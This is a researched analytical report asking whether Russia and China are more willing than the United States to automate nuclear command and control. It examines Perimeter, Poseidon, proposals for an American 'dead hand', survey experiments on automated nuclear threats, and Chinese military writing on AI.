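# Are Russia and China more willing than the United States to automate nuclear command and control?

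## What automating nuclear command means, and why Russia and China are expected to go further

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect a nuclear attack, decide on nuclear use and carry orders to the forces. The American and Soviet systems have used computers since the 1960s. American officials and analysts often say that Russia and China would automate more of this work than the United States would, perhaps even the decision to fire. How plausible this is depends on which part of the work they mean.

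*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Because nuclear command has so many parts, "Russia is automating its nuclear command" could describe a better radar filter or a machine that fires the missiles.

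### One attack, in order

Land-based missiles fired at another country take about 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine-launched missiles take about 15, according to *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). The defender has to respond within that time, unless its leaders choose to absorb the attack and retaliate later.

In the first stage, detection, satellites pick up the flash of a launch and radars pick up the missiles. Software turns the signals into an alarm without anyone having to act, and few people object to that. Newer AI may already be used at this stage. Participants at a workshop run by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI had a place in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signals processing. Yet Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote two months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put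 AI directly into its NC3. He and the participants probably mean different things by "AI" or "directly", since otherwise they could hardly both be right.

Next, someone has to judge whether the alarm is real. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles with the "highest" confidence, while a siren sounded and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, draw a lesson about how to design such displays. The satellite had measured a flash, and a screen that read "flash" would have left Petrov to interpret it, whereas "launch" was already an interpretation. Software can also assess an alarm, by checking one sensor against another and assigning a probability to the result.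 Whether a person must then confirm that assessment depends on procedure, which a government can change.

Decision support is software that sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. Both superpowers worked on it during the Cold War. The KGB built a program called VRYAN, which tracked the balance of forces between them and was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it whatever fitted the leadership's existing view, so its numbers reflected the leaders' own fears. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018), a RAND Corporation study, describes an American project from the late 1980s that tried to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans against Soviet mobile missiles, which bomber crews would then carry out. With decision support a person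 still has to act, but how much of the thinking that person does is an open question.

The launch decision is the choice to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president makes it, and Lowther and McGiffin estimate that the president may have at most six minutes to do so. A program could make the decision in a crude sense, by firing whenever preset conditions hold. The usual reason for wanting such a program is to build a dead hand, a system meant to ensure retaliation if a country's leaders die or lose contact with their forces. Russia's Perimeter is the famous example, though in most accounts its sensors can't launch the missiles without an officer in a bunker.

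An order then has to reach the forces through networks that the enemy is destroying. Both sides automated this step long ago. The American system that entered service in 1968 needed a person to start a message, but it could keep sending it after the command centres were destroyed. Moscow had an automated broadcast network for battle orders.

The last stage is the weapon's flight, which requires no human action. All ballistic missiles guide themselves, whichever country built them. Some newer weapons also steer around defences, and the most often mentioned is Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo. Software also matters just before launch. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russia reportedly programmed its missiles to revert to their wartime targets in the United States if they took off without a flight plan, and Russia and the United States could each reportedly retarget their whole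 missile force in ten seconds.

In both the United States and Russia, machines already do much of the work before a launch decision and nearly all of it afterwards. A claim that Russia or China would automate more therefore has to be about assessment, advice and, above all, the decision itself.

### People in the loop, and two kinds of software

Most governments that have commented on automating nuclear command promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that some step cannot happen unless a person acts. In a weaker arrangement, a person "on the loop" supervises a machine that proceeds unless someone stops it.

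Even the stronger arrangement guarantees less than it appears to. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times, the crews had the final say over firing but trusted a radar system that was wrong. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Psychologists call this automation bias. A president with six minutes to decide and a warning that appeared certain would probably be prone to it.

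The kind of software also matters. Nearly all the automation in the walk-through above is rule-based, meaning it follows instructions that people wrote beforehand, such as what to do if a certain sensor trips and a certain line is dead. Rule-based automation works well in situations its designers foresaw and badly in others. Machine learning finds patterns in examples and applies them to new cases, often in ways its designers cannot explain. It copes better with messy data, but an enemy can fool it with doctored inputs, and nobody has the examples to train it on because no one has ever fought a nuclear exchange.

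A state's ability to automate nuclear launch is a separate question from its willingness to do so. A rule-based machine that launches on a preset trigger doesn't require modern AI, and the Soviet Union reportedly considered and rejected one in the 1980s. Geist and Lohn write that neither American nor Soviet officials were inclined to give launch decisions to computers, partly because they "jealously reserved this prerogative for themselves" and partly because automatic retaliation does not help with harder problems, such as ending a crisis without a war. Better AI changes what machines can do in detection, assessment and advice. It has much less effect on whether leaders want to give up the final decision, which is what the claim about Russia and China depends on.

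### The argument from motives

Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* makes the bluntest version of the claim. It says Russia has already put its weapons "under autonomous control" through Perimeter, and infers that China will follow because China refused to discuss a ban. The claim about Russia conflicts with Geist and Lohn's account, in which Perimeter "would always require a human in the loop". The inference about China fits poorly with its public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

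A more careful version of the argument, best stated by Horowitz and colleagues, is based on governments' motives. Their central premise is that a government confident in its second strike, the ability to retaliate with whatever survives a first attack, gains little from automation and could lose a lot in an accident, while a government that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first half-hour of an attack may accept more risk. They put the United States in the first group. As for Russia and China, Geist and Lohn report that both appear to believe the United States is trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces, many of which are carried on trucks.

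The fear of a disarming strike is real, whether or not it is well founded. RAND's modelling suggested that a mobile launcher would be hard to hit even with a good tracking system, because covering a single one would take three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time. But an American capability needs only to look effective to frighten people in Moscow and Beijing. Still, automating the launch decision is only one of many remedies for that fear. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian worries about mobile missiles led to big silo-based missiles, active defences around the silos and a readiness to launch while an attack is under way, which is dangerous but still leaves the decision to a person.

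A regime that distrusts its subordinates and fears a coup might also automate its forces so that "a small number of trusted agents can maintain control", as Horowitz and colleagues put it. This is plausible, but the same distrust can discourage automation. A ruler who will not let generals hold the launch decision has an obvious reason not to give it to a program either, especially one that somebody else wrote and that he cannot overrule once it is running. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and predicts that no government will delegate launch to machines.

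The third premise is that Moscow has done something like this before. Horowitz and colleagues treat Perimeter as evidence that some nations weigh the risks of automation differently from others. It is the strongest evidence in the case because it concerns something a government built, not something it might want. But Perimeter reportedly works by passing launch authority down to junior officers, and the Soviets were not alone in delegating that authority. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also did so in various circumstances, so what was new in the Soviet system was that a machine triggered the handover.

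Finally, Russia and China disclose little about their nuclear command systems. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Delegating Destruction* that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not. Russia's silence leaves room for suspicion but does little to confirm it. It is also a difference between Russia and China, which the claim usually groups together.

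Lowther and McGiffin also assume, without giving evidence, that the scruples that "keep Americans awake at night" do not hold back Moscow or Beijing.

Specialists tend to stop short of concluding that Russia and China will go further than the United States. Geist and Lohn hedge their account of Perimeter with "reportedly" and "it seems", and they rely on Russian media for the claim that the system still runs and uses some kind of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues thought it likely that all three countries would explore nuclear uses of AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns about Russian and Chinese modernisation in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025). But the executive summary ties the degree of risk to three factors that can be examined for any of the three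 countries: the role of humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

In June 2026 an interviewer asked two other analysts roughly the question in this report's title. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) began their reply by noting "modest progress" towards agreement on human control and calling China's 2024 commitment "a valuable first step". They also said nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continues.

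### An American dead hand

Some Americans argue from the same motive as their country's rivals. In August 2019, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI-based dead hand of its own.

Their reasoning applies the argument from fear to the United States. They wrote that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They considered three options. The country could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles moved by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first on strategic warning. Or it could station weapons close to its rivals, to put them under the same time pressure and persuade them to negotiate. All three had drawbacks, so they added a fourth. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each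 kind of attack, and AI would then detect the attack, select the response and direct it.

Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. The two Americans were therefore proposing more automation than the Soviet Union is reported to have built. But they called AI "no panacea" and worried that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by playing it millions of times, as it can the board game Go. They also wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, not any one remedy. They returned to the idea in March 2024 with a second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks, the magazine that ran the original.

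The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *Strangelove redux* (2019), noted "some eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. O'Brien, a weapons analyst, gave the fullest reply in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), which first disputed the premise. O'Brien argued that Russia's new glide vehicle, Avangard, is slower than an ordinary missile over a long path, so it gives leaders more warning. A torpedo cannot reach the inland bomber base at Offutt, Nebraska. Cruise missiles off the coast near Washington are a real danger, but have been for decades.

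O'Brien's second objection would hold even if the threat had grown. A Go program always sees the true position of every stone, but in a crisis the enemy floods the sensors with false data and then starts destroying them. He accepted AI that helps analysts connect scattered reports, as an aid to human decisions. In 1962, for example, the CIA held photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963. He preferred cheaper ways to keep leaders able to give orders, such as mobile command posts and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft.

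O'Brien has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least on whether the threat requires a dead hand. But the exchange also shows that the reasoning supposedly distinctive of Moscow and Beijing appealed to Americans as soon as they doubted their own warning time. This supports Horowitz and colleagues, whose theory is about insecurity and would apply to an insecure United States too. It gives much less support to explanations based on national character. The two sides are still not equal, since two analysts writing in a magazine are very different from a government that has installed such a system.

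### Would an automated threat work?

Fear of a first strike is a defensive motive for automation, but there may also be an offensive one. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. The threat might be more credible if a computer were set to carry it out automatically, much as a driver in a game of chicken is more credible after throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because he can no longer swerve.

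Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three preregistered survey experiments in Britain (they filed their predictions before collecting the data). The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens at least one nuclear strike on NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the nuclear weapons. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch nuclear weapons automatically if Russian early warning detects such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

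In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Automation raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would fire by 12.3 percentage points, and of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13. It also made some of them more willing to back down. When the system was automated, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent when he kept control himself. Contrary to the predictions, automation did not significantly increase how threatening Russia seemed or raise support for military spending, perhaps because any nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits.

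The second study, in February 2024, tested milder wording on about 1,060 people, omitting the line about a computer making the final decision in place of Putin. The effect on belief in the threat persisted. The effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

In the third study, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order, and the result was the opposite. MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent either way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or that they saw an easier excuse to give voters for backing down. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact. Because automation did not change how likely the MPs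 thought a launch was, Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited".

So there is some evidence of a modest incentive to automate, though it is not quite consistent across groups. The evidence probably overstates the benefit of automation, because respondents learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the system was real and running. An actual government would have to convince its enemies of that, and it is hard to demonstrate software without revealing its weaknesses.

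The experiments measured how British targets react to a threat. Nobody who might order such a system took part, so the results are not evidence of any government's intentions. Russia was the only country making threats in the experiments, so they also cannot show whether an American or Chinese version would work better or worse, or which of the three countries would be most willing to try it. Russia is not the only country tempted to coerce others with nuclear threats. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), lists the United States in the Taiwan Strait crisis among past attempts at nuclear blackmail. It also points out that a leader might get the benefit by bluffing, without risking an accident. If so, a Russian announcement that its retaliation is automated would be poor evidence that it is.

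## Russia: Perimeter, Poseidon and military views on human control

Only a few people who worked on Soviet nuclear command, including the retired colonel Valery Yarynich, have described Perimeter in detail, and most later accounts rely on them. The American analyst Bruce Blair wrote the fullest early study in 1995. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book by Russian specialists, draws mainly on Yarynich and Blair, and one of its notes begins, "There is almost no information about the Russian command and control system." When several accounts of Perimeter agree, they may all be repeating Yarynich.

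### From the alarm to the command rockets

In peacetime, Russian missiles cannot fire even if somebody sends them a launch order. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the leadership first has to send a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible for an order to travel. After a warning of attack, the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, probably with the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send the command from their briefcase terminals. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) says the codes have to come from at least two of the three briefcases. Leaders can send the preliminary command without committing to war, and in a crisis they could send it before any alarm.

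The preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order retaliation by itself if certain conditions hold. Sensors must register nuclear explosions on Russian territory, from signs such as seismic shock, light and radiation, and the post must establish that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* reproduces a passage by David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, that gives much the same conditions. Hoffman describes duty officers waiting in hardened concrete globes deep underground. If permission was given in advance, the ground has shaken and all communication lines are dead, the officer in the globe "could launch the command rockets".

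These rockets carry radio transmitters. According to the 2001 chapter, they fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their own crews. Perimeter therefore removes the silo crews from a nuclear launch, though not, in most accounts, the officers in the bunker.

The United States had its own version, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. From the 1960s until 1991, the US Air Force kept a few Minuteman missiles with transmitters in place of warheads, ready to broadcast a recorded order to the nuclear forces. A crew would have launched them on orders from higher command, and the system used no blast sensors. American officers could also fire Minuteman missiles by radio from an aircraft, so the Soviet Union was not the only country that could bypass its silo crews.

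### Does a person have to act last?

Yarynich insisted that a person decides whether to launch. "If there are explosions and all communications are broken," he told Wired (Thompson, 2009), the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch". He also said the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985.

Viktor Surikov, one of the designers, gave a similar account in September 1993 to John Hines, who was interviewing Soviet officials for a Pentagon-funded study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Surikov said that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets on sensor readings if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently chief of the General Staff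 by then, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

Other witnesses disagreed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that several of Hines's interviewees said the automatic trigger was in place, for use only in a crisis. Of the four men they cite on the subject, Surikov and General Andrian Danilevich denied this, so the claim presumably comes from the other two, Vitalii Kataev and Korobushin. It is odd that Korobushin, who supposedly blocked the trigger, would say it existed. Perhaps Surikov was wrong about who opposed him, or perhaps the two men used the same name for different things. Hines wrote up the Surikov interview from notes, roughly a decade after the events, so it can't settle the matter.

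Soviet documents from the 1980s are better evidence. Podvig writes that they discuss switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the enemy about it, but they also show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. One reason, according to the 2001 chapter, is that in the original plan the rockets would have launched by themselves unless someone sent a stop order within a set time, and the people deciding on deployment worried that the order might not get through or might not work.

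So a person probably does have to act last, though Podvig adds that outsiders don't know how much freedom the reserve crew has. Some specialists remain unconvinced. The American missile expert Theodore Postol told Standard, in *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead*, that Russia likely has an automated retaliation system. But "automated" is used loosely in this debate and could describe a system in which an officer acts last.

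### How the officer could be wrong

Thompson was not very reassured by Yarynich's use of the word "can", because the choice would fall to a soldier alone in a bunker, surrounded by evidence that an enemy had just destroyed his country.

*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 RAND study by Barrett, uses a fault tree to work out how such a person might start a war by mistake. A fault tree is a diagram with the disaster at the top and the failures that would produce it underneath. For a mistaken launch through Perimeter, the system has to exist and work, Russian leaders have to switch it on in a crisis, it has to give a false indication of attack, and the operator has to let the launch go ahead. Preventing any one of these would prevent the launch.

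The false indication requires an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow at about the time that communications fail. A meteor could cause one. About eight asteroids a year explode with the force of a kiloton or more, though very few do so near Moscow. In Barrett's main scenario, terrorists detonate one nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another near Moscow. The official in the bunker feels the Moscow blast, loses his links to headquarters and never learns of the one near Washington. His console shows that every condition is met, and he has an hour to decide. An attack by a third country, such as China, might be even more dangerous, because it would probably target communications deliberately.

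Barrett assigns no probabilities to the failures in the Perimeter tree. Multiplying a small probability for each would probably understate the danger, because the failures are not independent. Leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis, which is also when networks overload, cyberattacks increase and an officer is most inclined to believe the worst. Barrett is also not quite consistent about the operator's role. In the text the operator makes "the final decision", but in the diagram the operator is only "letting Perimeter launch proceed", which sounds more like having a veto.

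Perimeter may also prevent some accidents. Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's interviewees, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads" in Moscow. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed alarm. Barrett cites Blair's view that a dead hand could be less dangerous than launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report missiles but before they land. If Blair was right, a country with more automation of this kind is not necessarily more reckless.

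### What an old system says about new software

Russian officers say that Perimeter still works. Ryabikhin reports that General Sergei Karakayev, who commands the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general from the same forces, later said that it was functioning and had been "improved", but did not make clear what he meant by either word. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand as a threat during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, but said nothing about how the system works. Trump responded by announcing that he was moving two submarines.

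Ryabikhin also reports a claim, which he calls unconfirmed, that artificial intelligence software runs the central component. The sequence above could run on fixed rules. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, warns that comparing such rule-based systems with today's deep learning is unhelpful because the two differ so much. In an article that the NATO Defense College reviewed, Vasily Burenok, a leading Russian military scientist, similarly criticised a "fashionable tendency" to call any equipment with a simple algorithm AI.

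Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, nevertheless treats Perimeter as evidence of present attitudes. In a passage that Fox News quoted, he wrote that its survival "implies the preference for semiautomatic, instead of fully automated, systems". This inference is weak, because armed forces keep old equipment for many reasons, including the cost of replacing it. The decision in the 1980s is better evidence, because the Soviet leadership rejected a design for an automatic trigger at a time when it feared a decapitation strike. But Akhromeev's generation was deciding on a rule-based trigger, so its decision does not show whether Vladimir Putin's generals would let a neural network advise them.

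Bendett's full report, CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), is more useful on that question. He thinks Russia is likely to apply AI in its nuclear command. He finds that Russian military writers want humans "firmly in the loop" in the near term but expect technology to replace them eventually. He warns that Russia may accept more risk in how it uses AI if it feels it is falling behind. Bendett relies mostly on public statements and Russian-language media, which he says have become scarcer since the invasion of Ukraine.

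### Early warning, where people matter less

Early warning is the part of nuclear command where Russian designers seem most clearly to have reduced the human role on purpose. Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, lists "maximum automation" of warning messages among the system's founding principles. The designers originally planned a visual channel on the satellites so that an operator could evaluate the situation alongside the computer, but they later dropped it. They argued that top professionals write and continually test the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training and is ruled by his emotions. In Ryabikhin's account, the software now sets the threat level and passes it up the chain of command. The operator reports the alarm over a separate channel and can argue that it is an error.

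According to Podvig, Stanislav Petrov looked for visual confirmation of a launch before he dismissed the 1983 alarm. Ryabikhin does not say when the designers removed the visual channel, but if he is right that they did, they took away the kind of check Petrov used.

How much this matters depends on whether Russia would retaliate on warning alone. Podvig argues that under the Soviet procedure, no one could order retaliation until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, partly because the country's radars could not detect missiles early enough for a decision based only on a warning. Russia's written doctrine has since changed. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the old procedure is still in place,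 since the geography has not changed. If it is not, the launch decision would depend heavily on the warning software, even with three men on the call.

Russian officers describe a larger human role than Ryabikhin does. Oleg Shakirov collected their views in the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), which draws on Russian military journals for its account of warning and command. In one case it describes, the equipment detected a missile launch, and personnel analysed the missile's flight before making the "final decision on the validity of the launch". A summary of the paper on Knowt, a site for study notes, identifies the source as Sergey Suchkov, head of the main missile-warning centre, and the launch as a North Korean one in March 2022. This account and Ryabikhin's could both be true, with the software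 sending the alarm and people assessing it afterwards. But a single North Korean missile leaves much more time for assessment than a mass attack would.

### Automated, but not automatic

The distinction Russian officers use most is between automated systems, which people operate, and automatic systems, which act without them. According to Knowt's summary, Karakayev says the system for delivering combat orders is automated, not automatic. He also rejects the idea that better AI will do away with human duty shifts. Igor Fazletdinov, a military scholar, holds that no level of AI would justify excluding people from the control of nuclear weapons, and the summary describes a strong consensus behind him. Yury Anoshko, who runs a company that builds warning systems, cited the *Terminator* films when arguing that people must make the decisions based on early-warning data.

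These statements deserve some weight because several come from military specialists writing for one another, which makes them more informative than a diplomat's assurance to foreigners. But the officers are also defending their own jobs. And a duty shift that presses a button in response to a software instruction is still operating an automated system in Karakayev's sense.

Russian specialists often propose mundane uses for AI. A 2015 model for supplying mobile missile units was meant to speed up decisions by a factor of 1.3 and double the chance of an order getting through under nuclear attack or jamming. In 2018 researchers built a neural network to predict when missile parts would wear out, and tested it on air conditioners. Burenok, who heads the institute that leads the defence ministry's AI research, however, calls AI a fundamental technology that could transform armed struggle and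 the wider contest between states. His argument is about conflict in general and is not a case for automatic nuclear retaliation.

Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute, comes closest to saying when Russia might automate further. He writes that a human "always remains" in Perimeter's chain of decisions. But fully automatic retaliation is technically feasible, and he thinks that handing authority to machines in advance "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates quickly. He wrote this before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Relations have since become about as bad as he could have had in mind, yet Shakirov's survey, published 21 months into the war, still found military writers insisting on human control, though some of the articles it covers are older. Stefanovich worries more that officers will remain in the process but form their views "solely" from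 what a machine concludes.

### Poseidon

Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Putin unveiled in 2018, is harder to classify. It carries a nuclear warhead and is supposed to cross an ocean by itself. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the torpedo's reactor had run under way for the first time. He also said that nothing could intercept it.

As far as outsiders can tell, people decide to launch Poseidon, which then steers itself. In that respect it resembles a ballistic missile, which nobody can recall after launch. The main difference is that Poseidon could take much longer to reach its target. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would need two and a half days to travel 6,000 kilometres. In that time, the war could end or the launch order could turn out to be a mistake. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and even very low frequencies reach only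 shallow depths and carry little data. A weapon running deep would have to come up or trail an antenna to receive a recall order. Outsiders don't know whether Russia has given Poseidon any way to receive one.

The navigation software makes many decisions during such a voyage, such as how to get around obstacles and perhaps defences, but it does not decide whether to start a nuclear war. The risk is that the software malfunctions with a warhead on board. Stefanovich calls AI in these vehicles "very useful" but also "very dangerous", because the vehicles might get out of control or run into an adversary's drones. According to Knowt's summary of Shakirov's paper, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, worries that Poseidon feeds the arms race while adding little to Russia's existing deterrent.

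Stefanovich also mentions possible roles in surveillance and mine-laying, which would require vehicles that stay at sea for long periods. Using an armed Poseidon this way would raise a harder problem, because it would need instructions for what to do if it lost contact, and one possible instruction is to attack. That would revive the automatic mode that the Soviet leadership rejected, this time without a bunker crew. In the test that Putin described, Poseidon was launched from a crewed submarine, which keeps the launch under human control.

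## China: what its strategists write, and how Americans read it

The dispute about Russia is mostly about Perimeter, a system that exists. Outsiders know of no Chinese equivalent, so the dispute about China concerns how its command is organised, which sensors it is building and what its strategists publish.

### Who gives the order

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body through which Xi Jinping runs the armed forces, holds authority over China's nuclear weapons. The government says little about procedure, so *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), takes most of the details from a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American military research body. According to that report, a nuclear strike order would most likely go straight from the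 commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. Command posts underground, on the road and in aircraft make it harder for an enemy to cut the forces off.

A shorter chain of command saves time, but people still give and carry out the orders. Johnson wrote in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020) that China kept its warheads apart from its missiles and that there was no evidence that Beijing had delegated launch authority in advance. Moscow and Washington both delegated such authority in some form during the Cold War. Outsiders don't know how China would retaliate if a decapitation strike killed the commission's members.

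### What launch on warning would change

Since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A country with that policy can wait for an attack to land and then retaliate, in which case a false alarm does little harm. The US Defense Department thinks China also wants to be able to launch on warning, before an attack lands. Alex Lewis Richter, in a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, cites the department's assessment that China is building satellites and ground sensors that would let it do so. Saalman's survey mentions long-range radars and radars designed to spot stealthy aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles, though it calls their development "alleged".

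Official Chinese texts don't settle whether the policy has changed. A November 2025 government white paper says that China is building up its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, had already found the same goals in the 2015 defence white paper.

If China adopted launch on warning, fast software would become much more valuable to it, because its leaders would have only minutes to tell a real attack from a false alarm, using data from many sensors at once. Chinese experts whom Richter cites think AI could screen the data and pick out false warnings, which would give leaders more time to respond. Others doubt that it would work, citing scarce training data and doctored inputs.

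The new radars are good evidence that China will automate more of its detection, but poor evidence that it will automate the launch decision. Better software could give the commission a few more minutes to think, or it could reduce the commission's role to approving the software's assessment. Launch on warning may even make a dead hand less attractive, because leaders who expect to fire before incoming missiles land have less need for a machine that retaliates after their deaths.

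Some Chinese military writers see the danger in a launch-on-warning posture. In October 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks that could "paralyse" nuclear weapons systems. A government under such an attack would have little time to find out who was responsible, and would feel more pressure to use its weapons if it relied on launching on warning.

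### What Chinese authors propose

PLA writing about military AI in general is enthusiastic. The PLA describes its modernisation as a progression from mechanised to "informatised" to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to run the battle. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, predicted a "profound military revolution". Other writers expect intelligent command systems to predict an enemy's moves and estimate the likely results of each option. These texts are mostly about conventional war, where a commander has to make thousands of quick decisions. An American reader who takes "intelligent decision-making" in one of them to include nuclear launch is making a large inference.

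Chinese authors who write specifically about nuclear weapons are more cautious, and many of them worry about whether China's nuclear forces would survive an attack. In an August 2018 paper for Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could cause trouble just by making a country's threat to retaliate less credible, even if it didn't destroy the country's ability to do so. They were referring to American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers, which they said worried both China and Russia. They feared that leaders under this pressure might strike first, or that an arms race might force countries to deploy unsafe AI. They meant that last point as a warning, though it could be mistaken for a Chinese plan if quoted alone. Their remedies included deception, stronger silos and attacks on the enemy's sensors. They also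 thought that better reconnaissance could reassure governments that don't trust each other.

Zhang Dongdong, of Dalian Maritime University, was more hopeful in 2022. According to Saalman, Zhang argued that AI could make early warning more reliable, help verify arms control agreements, and improve both nuclear command systems and "autonomous nuclear delivery platforms". The last phrase refers to how a weapon travels, not to the decision to launch it.

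In February 2025 the party magazine *People's Tribune* carried two more sceptical articles. Lu Chuanying, a civilian specialist in cyberspace governance, wrote that AI inside nuclear control systems would be opaque, so people would doubt its decisions in an emergency. Zhu Qichao, of the National University of Defense Technology, wrote about the weaponisation of AI, in an article that Saalman cites among those raising concerns about escalation, accountability and nuclear misuse. Although Zhu writes from a military university, this article doesn't sound noticeably bolder than Lu's.

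PLA authors seem to dwell more on attack. A July 2021 opinion article in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, described how swarms of drones could get through air defences and hit missiles, command posts and warning systems before China could retaliate. Some civilian scholars think such fears are overdone. A 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* argued that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy reinforced silos and would struggle to find launchers hidden in mountain caves. If that is right, China has less reason to take risks with automation.

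No author named in the accounts by Saalman, Richter, and Su and Yuan proposes that a machine should order a launch. The closest is a passage translated by Su and Yuan that lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons. The first two are intelligence analysis and better command systems. The third is to build more autonomous launchers and improve the "autonomous strike capability" of nuclear weapons. Another passage describes this as technically achievable, with reliability, legal and moral opinion, and military trust as the main obstacles.

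The passage could describe an autonomous launcher that drives, hides and aims by itself while it waits for a human order, or one that fires without such an order. It is also unclear whose launchers the passage is about. Su and Yuan present the list as Chinese research into what AI could do for nuclear command, but Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, gives nearly the same list as something Chinese analysts watch for in other military powers. The same scholar worked on both papers, so even a specialist can find it hard to separate Chinese plans from Chinese observations.

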